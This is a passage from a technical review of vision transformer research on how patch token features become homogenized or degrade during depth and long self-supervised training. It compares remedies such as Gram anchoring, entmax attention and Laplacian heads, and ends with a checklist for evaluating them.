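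| Decoders can't recover local content from deep tokens | NeuTRENO | NeuTRENO, with a small $\tilde{\lambda}$ at first | Combine deep tokens with earlier ones |
| Attention maps repeat across blocks but still differ between heads | Re-attention | Re-attention, starting with each head unmixed | None of these methods |
| MLPs cause most of the rise | A patch-level loss | A patch-level loss | Subtract the mean token |

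If the content is compressed but still decodable, subtracting the mean or whitening the tokens is a better first step than changing attention, even when retraining is possible. For a deep model that trains poorly, adding LayerScale and adjusting the skipping rate are still the first changes to try.

NeuTRENO is the attention change to try first for dense tasks, because it adds almost no overhead and is supported by a segmentation result. FeatScale is easier to add to a finished model, but any gain needs to be checked against the same model given the same amount of extra training without FeatScale. The Hopfield method and the eigenvalue constraint are better suited to experiments than to repairing a model already in use.

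## Patch features that degrade during long self-supervised training

Patch tokens at a fixed layer can also get worse during training, even while the class token keeps improving. Unlike degradation with depth, this decline shows up only when comparing checkpoints of the same model. The clearest case is DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, whose largest model has 40 blocks and 6.7 billion parameters.

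### Better classification, worse segmentation

*DINOv3* trained models with the DINO loss on class tokens and the iBOT loss on patch tokens. During training, it measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier on the class token and VOC segmentation with a linear layer on the patch tokens. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance fell after about 200,000 steps in both the largest model and one with 1.1 billion parameters. In the largest model, it ended below its early level. The problem appears in long runs of models larger than ViT-L.

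In similarity maps at 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become highly similar to it. The cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens rose gradually over the same period.

High-norm tokens don't explain the decline in patch features. The model had four register tokens, the usual fix for high-norm tokens, and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable throughout training. Other kinds of outliers did appear as training continued.

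### How this differs from homogenization with depth

If patch tokens all move toward the class token, they also move toward one another. If the cosine between the class token and the patch tokens averages $c$, the mean cosine among the patch tokens must be at least about $c^2$. For $c = 0.8$ this bound is 0.64, which is substantial homogenization, but for $c = 0.3$ it is only 0.09. A modest rise in similarity to the class token is therefore a poor measure of how alike the patches have become.

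The similarity maps from DINOv3 became irregular, with high values in the wrong places. This suggests a different change from a growing mean component, which makes a map brighter everywhere. Mean raw cosine could miss this change, because the average may not move if a roof patch becomes less similar to the rest of the roof and more similar to the sky. Comparing the whole Gram matrix, which contains the similarities between all pairs of patch tokens, across checkpoints would detect it.

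The drop in segmentation score is stronger evidence of damage than the similarity maps. A trained linear layer can compensate for a constant vector shared by every token, so a large offset alone wouldn't lower the score. But the score doesn't show whether the patch features have lost colour or texture.

### Gram anchoring

The remedy in *DINOv3* uses an earlier checkpoint of the same model, the Gram teacher, as a reference for how similar the patches of an image should be:

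1. Pass the same large crop through the current network (the student) and the Gram teacher.
2. Rescale every patch token to length one. With 256 patches, this gives two matrices of 256 rows, $X_S$ for the student and $X_G$ for the Gram teacher.
3. Multiply each matrix by its transpose to get a 256 by 256 table of cosines.
4. Penalize the squared differences between the two tables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2.$$

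In an example with two roof patches and one sky patch, the roof tokens in the Gram teacher have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with the sky token. In the student, the roof–roof cosine is unchanged, but the roof–sky cosines have risen to 0.6. Each of the two roof–sky pairs appears twice in the Gram matrix, so the loss is $4 \times 0.4^2 = 0.64$.

Rotating all the student's tokens together doesn't change the loss, so the network can keep changing what each feature direction represents. The loss doesn't subtract the mean component before comparing the student's and teacher's similarity tables, so it pulls both the overall level and the pattern of similarity toward the teacher's.

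The researchers added this loss only after one million steps, to save computation. Every 10,000 steps, they replaced the Gram teacher with the slowly updated copy of the network that supplied the DINO and iBOT targets. The patch similarities had largely recovered by the first replacement, so the new teacher was a usable reference.

A further version gives the Gram teacher images at twice the normal resolution, then shrinks its grid of tokens to the student's size. This averages neighbouring tokens, which smooths out stray ones.

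| Gram teacher taken from | Teacher's input | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU, %) | Depth error on NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gram loss | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | Normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000 | Double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000 | Double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A Gram teacher taken from step one million worked less well, as one would expect if its similarities had already degraded. The 5.4-point gain on ADE20K is larger than the loss during the long run, because 2.1 points of it came from the double-resolution input, which the original training did not use.

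Dense scores improved within the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of the training that came before. This quick recovery suggests that the weights needed only small changes. It doesn't show that the degraded tokens still held the missing local content, because the network receives the pixels of every training image and can learn to extract that content again.

The iBOT loss fell faster once the Gram loss was active, while the DINO loss hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the Gram and iBOT losses affect the tokens in similar ways, and that the DINO loss had come to dominate as training progressed.

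### The choice of anchor

Weng and colleagues tested whether the choice of Gram teacher matters. They trained ViT-B and ViT-L on ImageNet for 300 epochs with DINO and iBOT, adding the Gram loss at epoch 260. In the standard version, the Gram teacher was the same model's epoch-250 checkpoint. In DINO-Gram, it was the epoch-250 checkpoint of a model trained without iBOT. The student received crops with some patches masked, while the Gram teacher received the full crops, so the student also had to infer the similarities of the masked patches.

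For ViT-B, the DINO anchor restored nearly all the matching ability that iBOT had cost:

| ViT-B model | Patch matching, last block (%) | Object tracking in video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT | 24.8 | 55.5 |
| With standard Gram anchoring | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| With DINO-Gram | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Plain DINO, for comparison | about 42 | 61.8 |

Local Appearance Decodability, the linear test for colour and texture, changed little in ViT-B, as did segmentation and detection performance. The anchor changed the similarities between tokens but made little more of each patch's appearance linearly decodable.

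The pattern reversed in ViT-L, where DINO-Gram improved all six appearance scores at the last block but made patch matching worse. The largest gains were in edge orientation and texture, though all six scores stayed below those of plain DINO. Standard anchoring improved ViT-L's segmentation and detection but hurt its tracking. DINO-Gram improved tracking and copy detection but made segmentation and detection somewhat worse.

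Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor passes on whatever its teacher's similarities preserve. Plain DINO has better matching in small models and more decodable appearance in large ones, and DINO-Gram restored both properties. This fits the explanation, but the results are single point estimates. The DINO checkpoint also served as the anchor for only ten epochs, because both versions switched to a copy of their own current network at epochs 270, 280 and 290. A run that kept the DINO anchor to the end would show how much more it could influence the student.

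Degradation also appeared in smaller models in these experiments than in DINOv3. In the two smaller models trained with iBOT, several matching scores declined over long stretches of training, especially near the end, while plain DINO scores generally held steady or improved. ViT-L and ViT-H showed no sustained decline. DINOv3's segmentation problem appears only in models larger than ViT-L. Both trends may be real because matching and segmentation are different tasks, but a recovery in ViT-B is weak evidence about what went wrong in a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

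### Background patches as a shortcut

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, trace poor patch features to what they call lazy aggregation. An image-level loss doesn't specify where the object is, and attention can move information between any patches. The network therefore spreads the object's content into the many background patches and builds its summary of the image from them.

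Their main measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images with a single labelled object in which the patch token most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. A supervised ViT scores 42.7% and a ResNet 68.4%. Adding registers removed the high-norm tokens but lowered the ViT's score slightly, to 41.5%, so those tokens aren't the cause of this misplacement either.

Two experiments target the two parts of the explanation. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. With fewer background patches, a patch picked at random would also land in the box more often, which may account for much of that rise. The second experiment limited attention to small windows:

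| ViT-S layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This is better evidence because the number of patches stays the same. It shows that long-range attention contributes to the misplacement, but it can't establish that the network uses background patches as a shortcut, since reducing mixing of any kind would keep tokens closer to their own patches.

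A masking test by Shi and colleagues is also ambiguous. Blanking out the patches most similar to the class token didn't reduce accuracy, even with more than half the image gone, while blanking out the least similar patches reduced it sharply. Accuracy evidently didn't depend on the pixels in the most similar patches. But their positions remained in the grid, so the network could still have used those tokens to hold information about the object.

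Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its image summary. It smooths each patch token across its channels with a low-pass filter. Then, in each channel, it scores every patch by dividing the smoothed value by the size of the change that smoothing made. It averages the original values of the $K$ highest-scoring patches in that channel, so different channels can draw on different patches.

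The reasoning behind the filter is doubtful. Shi and colleagues expect object patches to vary less from channel to channel, but channels have no natural order, so neighbouring channels needn't have anything to do with each other. Their own ablation suggests that selection matters more than smoothing. These results are for a ViT-B trained to match images with text:

| How the network pools patches | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation without segmentation training (mIoU, %) |
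|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Largest value in each channel | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K = 98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 |

Taking the largest value in each channel brings most of the segmentation gain but lowers ImageNet accuracy. LaSt-ViT avoids this drop. For a DINO model, it also raises Point-in-Box from 44.5% to 69.7%, close to the 71.1% of a ResNet trained the same way, and removes high-norm tokens without adding registers.

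### Separate weights for the class token and the patches

Marouani and colleagues found that LayerNorm separates the class token from the patch tokens before attention. They think the two kinds of token interfere because they share the same weights, so the network has to use part of its capacity to keep them distinct. They therefore give the class token its own copy of certain weights, while all tokens still attend to one another.

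A ViT-L was trained with the DINOv2 method for 600,000 steps. Learned biases were added to the keys and values to suppress high-norm tokens without registers and keep them out of the comparison.

| Separate weights for | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average segmentation (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 85.4 | 64.5 |
| Normalization layers | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 |
| Query, key and value maps in the first third of the blocks | not reported | 85.4 | 64.7 |
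| Both | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 |
| Normalization layers, plus MLPs in the first third | 22% | 85.1 | 65.2 |

Extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain, because separate MLPs add far more parameters than separate normalization but don't improve results further. Location also matters, since separating all the weights in the first half of the blocks improved segmentation, while separating them in the second half left it at 64.5%.

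On ADE20K, the full change raised the score from 45.7% to 47.3% with no treatment for high-norm tokens, from 45.6% to 47.5% with registers, and from 46.2% to 48.4% with the learned biases. It therefore corrects a problem largely separate from high-norm tokens. The advantage appeared early in training and grew over time, so the change may both improve the patch features early on and slow their later decline.

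### Semantic diffusion and sparse attention

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) proposes a broader explanation, semantic diffusion, in which content about the whole image spreads into patch tokens further than the patches justify when the model is trained with an image-level objective. Su aims to make attention more selective without cutting patches off from their context, since background often helps identify what a patch shows.

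The change replaces the softmax in every layer with entmax-1.5, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For a row of attention scores $z$, the weights are

$$\mathrm{entmax}_{1.5}(z)_i = \left[\frac{z_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

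The low-pass theorem of Wang and colleagues requires every attention weight to be positive, so it doesn't apply when entmax sets some weights to zero. With two tokens, a token attends only to itself if its own score is at least 2 higher than the other's, so no mixing takes place. But entmax still computes averages, so it can't restore differences already lost.

Su trained four versions of a ViT-S/16 with DINO for 200 epochs on ImageNet:

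| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC (mIoU, %) | ADE20K (mIoU, %) | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate class-token weights | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

The gain of almost 6 points on VOC is large for such a small change. On depth estimation, entmax reduced the error by at most 0.005 on any of three datasets, and registers or separate weights did better on some of them. Su suggests the depth test hides the benefit, because its linear layer also receives the class token and patch tokens from four layers.

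These results all come from one small architecture and one training length, without repeated runs from different random seeds, as Su acknowledges. The smaller differences in the table could be noise. The evidence that entmax reduces diffusion is also indirect. Segmentation is better and the colour maps of the patch features are cleaner, but other effects of sparser attention could explain either improvement.

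### Experiments that separate the explanations

Most of the successful remedies fit more than one explanation. For example, sparser attention should help whether background patches absorb the object's content, the class token interferes with the patches, or attention averages too much. Applying entmax only to the patches' attention to the class token, or only to their attention to one another, would help distinguish these explanations.

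The background explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing of the degradation. Shi and colleagues found that the Point-in-Box score was already low when supervised training began and barely rose, from about 0.42 to 0.44, while accuracy climbed. A problem present from the start can't by itself explain why DINOv3's segmentation improved for 200,000 steps and then got worse. Point-in-Box is also a poor guide to segmentation quality, since shallow layers in Su's DINO model scored higher on it than deep ones but produced much worse segmentation.

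DINOv3's patch features declined even though it had a patch loss from the start, so a lack of patch-level supervision doesn't fully explain the degradation either. Marouani and colleagues attribute the decline they saw in DeiT III to the missing patch loss. VOC segmentation peaked midway through supervised training and then dropped sharply. Separate weights helped in the first half of training, but in ViT-L the later drop erased the gain.

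CaiT's results are hard to explain if patch features degrade because patches share weights with the class token. CaiT adds the class token only after the main blocks, so patches don't share those blocks with it and should have better features. But when Marouani and colleagues trained CaiT with the DINOv2 method, it scored 43.5% on ADE20K, against 45.7% for the standard model and 47.3% for the one with separate weights. Interacting with the class token in the early blocks seems to help the patches, provided each has suitable weights.

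Su's probes also count against the simplest version of semantic diffusion, in which patch tokens turn into copies of the class token. Giving the segmentation layer the class token along with each patch token improved the scores and removed much of the drop in the last layers. If the patch tokens had already contained all the information in the class token, adding it would have made no difference.

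DINOv3 trained its smaller models for more than a million steps with the same losses, but took the targets from the finished 7-billion-parameter model instead of a slowly updated copy of the student. It reports no loss of patch consistency in these models and left out Gram anchoring. The fixed teacher may explain this, since in ordinary training the student and its teacher can drift together. Most of these students are no larger than ViT-L, where the problem might not have arisen anyway, so the 0.8-billion-parameter one is the most informative.

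### When retraining isn't possible

*GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gram matrix without changing any weights. It runs a few consecutive blocks of a frozen DINOv3 a second time and measures how much this would change each patch's similarities to all the others at the last layer. It then multiplies each patch's update by $e^{-d/m}$, where $d$ is that patch's change and $m$ is the median change in the image. A patch with the median change receives 37% of its update, and one with three times the median receives 5%.

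GramLoop addresses a different problem, poor performance on corrupted or unusual images, and its gains are small. Detection on COCO-O, a set of images in unfamiliar styles, rose from 66.26 to 66.52 mean average precision, and segmentation on ordinary ADE20K images rose from 62.55% to 62.72%. The method is designed to preserve the frozen model's own Gram matrix, so it would also preserve similarities that long training had already degraded. For such a model, an earlier checkpoint is a better source of patch features, if one is available.

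## Checking whether a remedy worked, and when smoothing is useful

Papers that propose a remedy often show that cosine similarity between patch tokens fell. A network can reduce this similarity without recovering any image content, and greater similarity helps in some tasks.

### Distinct tokens with no image content

Suppose the three patch tokens of an image have all collapsed to $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, whatever the patches show. Now add a vector of length 10 to each token, using a different direction for each position but the same three vectors for every image:

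$$(10, 10, 0, 0), \qquad (10, 0, 10, 0), \qquad (10, 0, 0, 10).$$

The mean raw cosine falls from 1 to 0.5, and the deviation-to-mean ratio rises from 0 to 0.71. The centred effective rank is 2, the maximum for three tokens. With vectors of length 30, the cosine would be only 0.1. Yet a decoder still can't recover whether a patch was bright or dark, because the differences between tokens are the same whether the image shows a dog or a wall.

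Subtracting each position's average over many images reveals the problem, because it makes the three tokens identical again. Subtracting each image's mean token doesn't, because the added differences remain. Similarity measurements on a repaired model should therefore include the patch-specific remainder left after subtracting the position averages.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave several models white noise, which contains no objects or spatial structure. The last-layer keys still formed smooth patterns across the grid. In DINOv3, 95% of the variance between patches repeated from one noise image to the next, compared with 22% in DINO. On photographs, the directions that carry this fixed pattern accounted for 53% of the variance between patches in DINOv2-B and 65% in DINOv3-B.

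The template interferes with methods that find an object by grouping patches with similar keys. Lin and colleagues scaled down its directions, using measurements from a single noise image. One such method then located an object in 65.4% of VOC07 images with DINOv2-B, up from 47.7%, and in 68.1% with DINOv3-B, up from 42.5%. Scaling down the same number of random directions brought no improvement. The scaling is invertible, so the keys must already have contained the information needed to find the objects.

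They also found that adding DINOv3-B's template to DINO-B's keys reduced object discovery to about DINOv3-B's level once the template accounted for a similar share of the variance. Adding a template shuffled across positions was just as harmful. The template's vectors sum to roughly zero over the patches, so adding them should lower the raw cosine similarity between keys. Results can therefore get worse even when similarity falls.

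A patch-level loss can strengthen such a template. In two small models trained with the same data order, augmentation, schedule and seed, adding iBOT's patch loss kept the template strong in the last block and made object discovery worse.

Whether position is a nuisance also depends on the method. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) found that DINOv3 patches tend to match patches at the same position in unrelated images. Its method uses a noise image to find the directions that encode position. It removes them when matching across images but keeps them when clustering patches within an image, where position helps form compact regions. The paper reports a much weaker effect in DINOv2 than Lin and colleagues did, perhaps because it looked at similarity maps between images instead of variance within one.

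### When averaging improves the signal

Smoothing can remove noise as well as useful differences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, separate the two effects in a graph with two classes of nodes. Each node starts with a number drawn from its class's normal distribution and repeatedly averages over its neighbours. Averaging within a class reduces noise, which they call denoising, while averaging between classes brings the class means together, which they call mixing. The best possible accuracy depends on

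$$z = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{2\sigma},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a class.

Suppose the class means start 2 apart and $\sigma = 1$, so $z = 1$ and the best classifier has a 16% error rate. Each node then averages 100 neighbours, three quarters of them from its own class. This halves the distance between the means but cuts the noise to a tenth, so $z$ rises to 5 and the error rate falls below one in a million. After more rounds, each node has drawn on most of the graph, so the noise stops falling while the means keep moving closer together. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) reports a similar result for another graph model, where one step of smoothing reduces classification error but unlimited smoothing increases it.

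A remedy that blocks mixing may also block denoising. Wu and colleagues show this for a method that feeds each node's original features back in at every layer, much as NeuTRENO does with early values. The method made deep networks more robust, but it worked best at a shallow depth and did worse than plain averaging on some graphs.

### Laplacian heads

Zhang and Papyan give a vision transformer a more direct way to control smoothing. An ordinary head adds $AXW_VW_O$ to the tokens, leaving out normalization. A Laplacian head replaces $A$ with $I - A$ and adds

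$$(I - A)XW_VW_O,$$

which depends on how far each token is from its attention-weighted average. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, the matrix that describes how heat spreads over a graph.

With the earlier two-token matrix (weights 0.7 and 0.3), a residual connection and a single value weight $h$, an ordinary head changes both the mean of the tokens and the difference between them. A Laplacian head multiplies the difference by $1 + 0.6h$ and leaves the mean unchanged, although the mean also shifts for attention matrices whose columns don't sum to one. The head can therefore smooth or sharpen, depending on the learned weights. With $h = -1$, it shrinks the difference to 0.4 times its original size, and with $h = 1$, it enlarges the difference to 1.6 times.

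In the supervised models, the new heads made the tokens of each image more alike. The averages for different classes also moved toward neural collapse, in which each class gathers around one point and the points spread out at equal angles. Zhang and Papyan argue that collapse can help when the resulting arrangement suits the task. This is plausible for classification, because every patch of an image shares the same label, but the same collapse would ruin segmentation.

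More smoothing improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only up to a point on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.0% when all 12 heads were made Laplacian. ImageNet accuracy peaked at 82.7% with three Laplacian heads and fell to 82.3% with 12, although similarity kept rising. Results for a six-head ViT-S trained with the DINO and iBOT losses also peaked at an intermediate number of Laplacian heads. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations for segmentation.

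| Laplacian heads per layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 30.3 ± 0.7 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 31.1 ± 0.6 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 31.8 ± 0.8 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 30.0 ± 1.1 |

In these models, the variance of the patch tokens was concentrated in fewer directions, and colour maps of the top three directions followed object outlines more clearly. This kind of smoothing can help segmentation, as long as tokens from different objects remain distinguishable.

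### Agreement within an object and across the image

A segmentation layer has to give the same label to every patch of a roof, so differences between a sunlit tile and a shaded one only make its job harder. But it also has to separate the roof from the sky. If an image has object masks, the squared size of the deviation component splits into two parts:

$$\|D\|_F^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k n_k \|c_k - \bar{x}\|^2}_{B} + \underbrace{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \|x_i - c_k\|^2}_{W}.$$

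Here, $c_k$ is the average token of object $k$, $n_k$ is its number of patches, and $\bar{x}$ is the average token of the image. $B$ measures differences between objects, and $W$ measures differences within them. The share $B/(B+W)$ is high when patch tokens are similar within objects and differ between them, while a low deviation-to-mean ratio means that tokens are similar across the whole image.

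In the next example, two roof tokens are $(10, 3, 1)$ and $(10, 3, -1)$, and two sky tokens are $(10, -3, 1)$ and $(10, -3, -1)$. The second channel identifies the object and the third holds texture.

| Change to the tokens | Deviation-to-mean ratio | Between-object share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 90% |
| Remove the texture | 0.30 | 100% |
| Shrink all deviations to a tenth | 0.03 | 90% |
| Remove the object channel | 0.10 | 0% |

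Removing the texture makes segmentation easier, but segmentation is impossible without the object channel, even though the ratio stays higher than when all the deviations shrink.

Position can inflate the between-object share because objects occupy connected areas, so it is best to subtract the position averages first and compare pairs of patches that are similar distances apart.

Another way to measure agreement within objects is to train a decoder, as *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) does, to predict from two patch tokens whether they belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this signal weakens with distance before levelling off. It is also weaker on large objects and less reliable at separating two objects of the same class, and a single average score would hide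 all of these failures.

### Where smoothing within objects does harm

Making an object's patch tokens more alike is harmful if the task depends on the differences between them. Finding a scratch on a car door requires the damaged patch's token to differ from those of the rest of the door, and copy detection may depend on the exact texture of a surface. A higher between-object share would be a bad sign for either task.

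Homogenization also hurts methods that compare tokens directly more than methods with a trained output layer, because that layer can learn to ignore a shared vector or amplify a weak direction. This may be why DINOv2 and DINOv3 do well on dense tasks with trained layers but do much worse than DINO when Lin and colleagues group patches by cosine similarity.

Some methods speed up vision transformers by using relations between tokens to decide which ones to process. *GTP-ViT* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks tokens by their attention weights and passes the content of low-ranked tokens to related ones before dropping them. If attention is nearly uniform, the ranking carries little information. Dropping tokens also makes the remaining attention smoother, so *GTP-ViT* sets the smallest attention weights to zero. *No Token Left Behind* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead lets low-ranked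 tokens skip a layer unchanged, so they also avoid that layer's averaging.

These methods also show that classifiers can tolerate a good deal of redundancy. GTP-ViT cut DeiT-Small's computation by 26% without retraining, and accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.5%. This result is weak evidence about segmentation, which needs a separate output for each location.

### A checklist for a proposed remedy

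1. **Give both versions the same training length, augmentation and tuning.** Any of these can change accuracy by as much as the remedy does. In a deep model, the baseline should also have LayerScale and a suitable block-skipping rate, because poor optimization can look like oversmoothing.
2. **Train both versions with at least three seeds.** In the DINO runs with Laplacian heads, segmentation scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points, so a one-point gain from a single pair of runs could be noise.
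3. **Test image-level and dense tasks.** Su's sparse attention left ImageNet accuracy about the same but raised VOC segmentation by almost six points. If the intended use compares tokens directly, one of the dense tasks should do so too.
4. **Measure similarity after centring and after subtracting position averages.** Raw cosine can fall because the shared offset shrank or because the network added a fixed vector at each position.
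5. **Decode local attributes, with neighbouring pixels as a control.** Only this kind of test shows whether a token holds more about its own patch, since similarity measures the size and direction of differences but not their content.
6. **Change similarity alone.** Multiply the deviation component of the baseline's final tokens by a constant until its ratio matches the repaired model's, then retrain only the output layer. This adds no image content, so if it produces the same gain, the remedy was unnecessary. Shrinking the repaired model's deviations gives the reverse test. Neither changes similarity during training, so a training run with only a similarity penalty is useful too.

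If a remedy works by preserving content, decoders should recover colour or texture detail from each token that they couldn't predict from its neighbours. Performance should improve most on tasks that need this detail, and removing the directions that encode it should eliminate much of the improvement.

A remedy that makes the model easier to optimize should lower the training loss sooner and help deep models more than shallow ones. Its advantage should shrink when the baseline is trained with better settings. Decoding scores may hardly change, or may improve only as much as they do in an equally accurate baseline.

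If a remedy helps because it adds supervision, it should help shallow models too, mainly on whatever the new labels specify. A loss that uses the same labels without penalizing similarity should also do about as well. More than one of these explanations may apply, so each needs its own control.

### Applying the checklist to patch diversification

The three losses in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* make a good test case because the paper includes more ablations than most.

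| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Equal training | 400 epochs for DeiT with and without the losses, but different augmentation |
| Seeds | Three runs of the 12-block DeiT-Base with the losses; no repeats for its baseline |
| Tasks | Classification with DeiT and Swin; segmentation with Swin only |
| Similarity | Raw absolute cosine only |
| Local content | No decoding test |
| Similarity alone | The cosine loss raised the 24-block DeiT-Base from 82.1% to 82.5% but added nothing to the other two losses |

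The evidence shows that the full recipe improves DeiT's ImageNet accuracy and lowers raw similarity, but not that lower similarity caused most of the gain or that the tokens kept more local content.

Added supervision probably explains part of the improvement. The mixing loss was the most effective single loss in the 24-block DeiT, and the researchers describe it as equivalent to the patch-level loss of another model, LV-ViT, which had a different motivation. In Swin-Base, however, the mixing loss alone brought no gain, the cosine loss alone added 0.1 points, and the two together added 0.3. These differences are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

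Regularization and easier training probably contributed as well. Without random erasing, an augmentation that blanks out part of an image, the baseline 12-block DeiT-Base scored 77.5%, while the version with the patch losses stayed at 82.7%. The larger gains at 24 blocks also suggest this.

The most useful missing experiment is to train the 24-block DeiT-Base with and without the contrastive loss, using the same CutMix images, LayerScale and three seeds. Decoding colour and texture after subtracting the position averages would show whether the loss preserves patch content or mainly position. A segmentation test on the same models would show whether the difference matters for segmentation.
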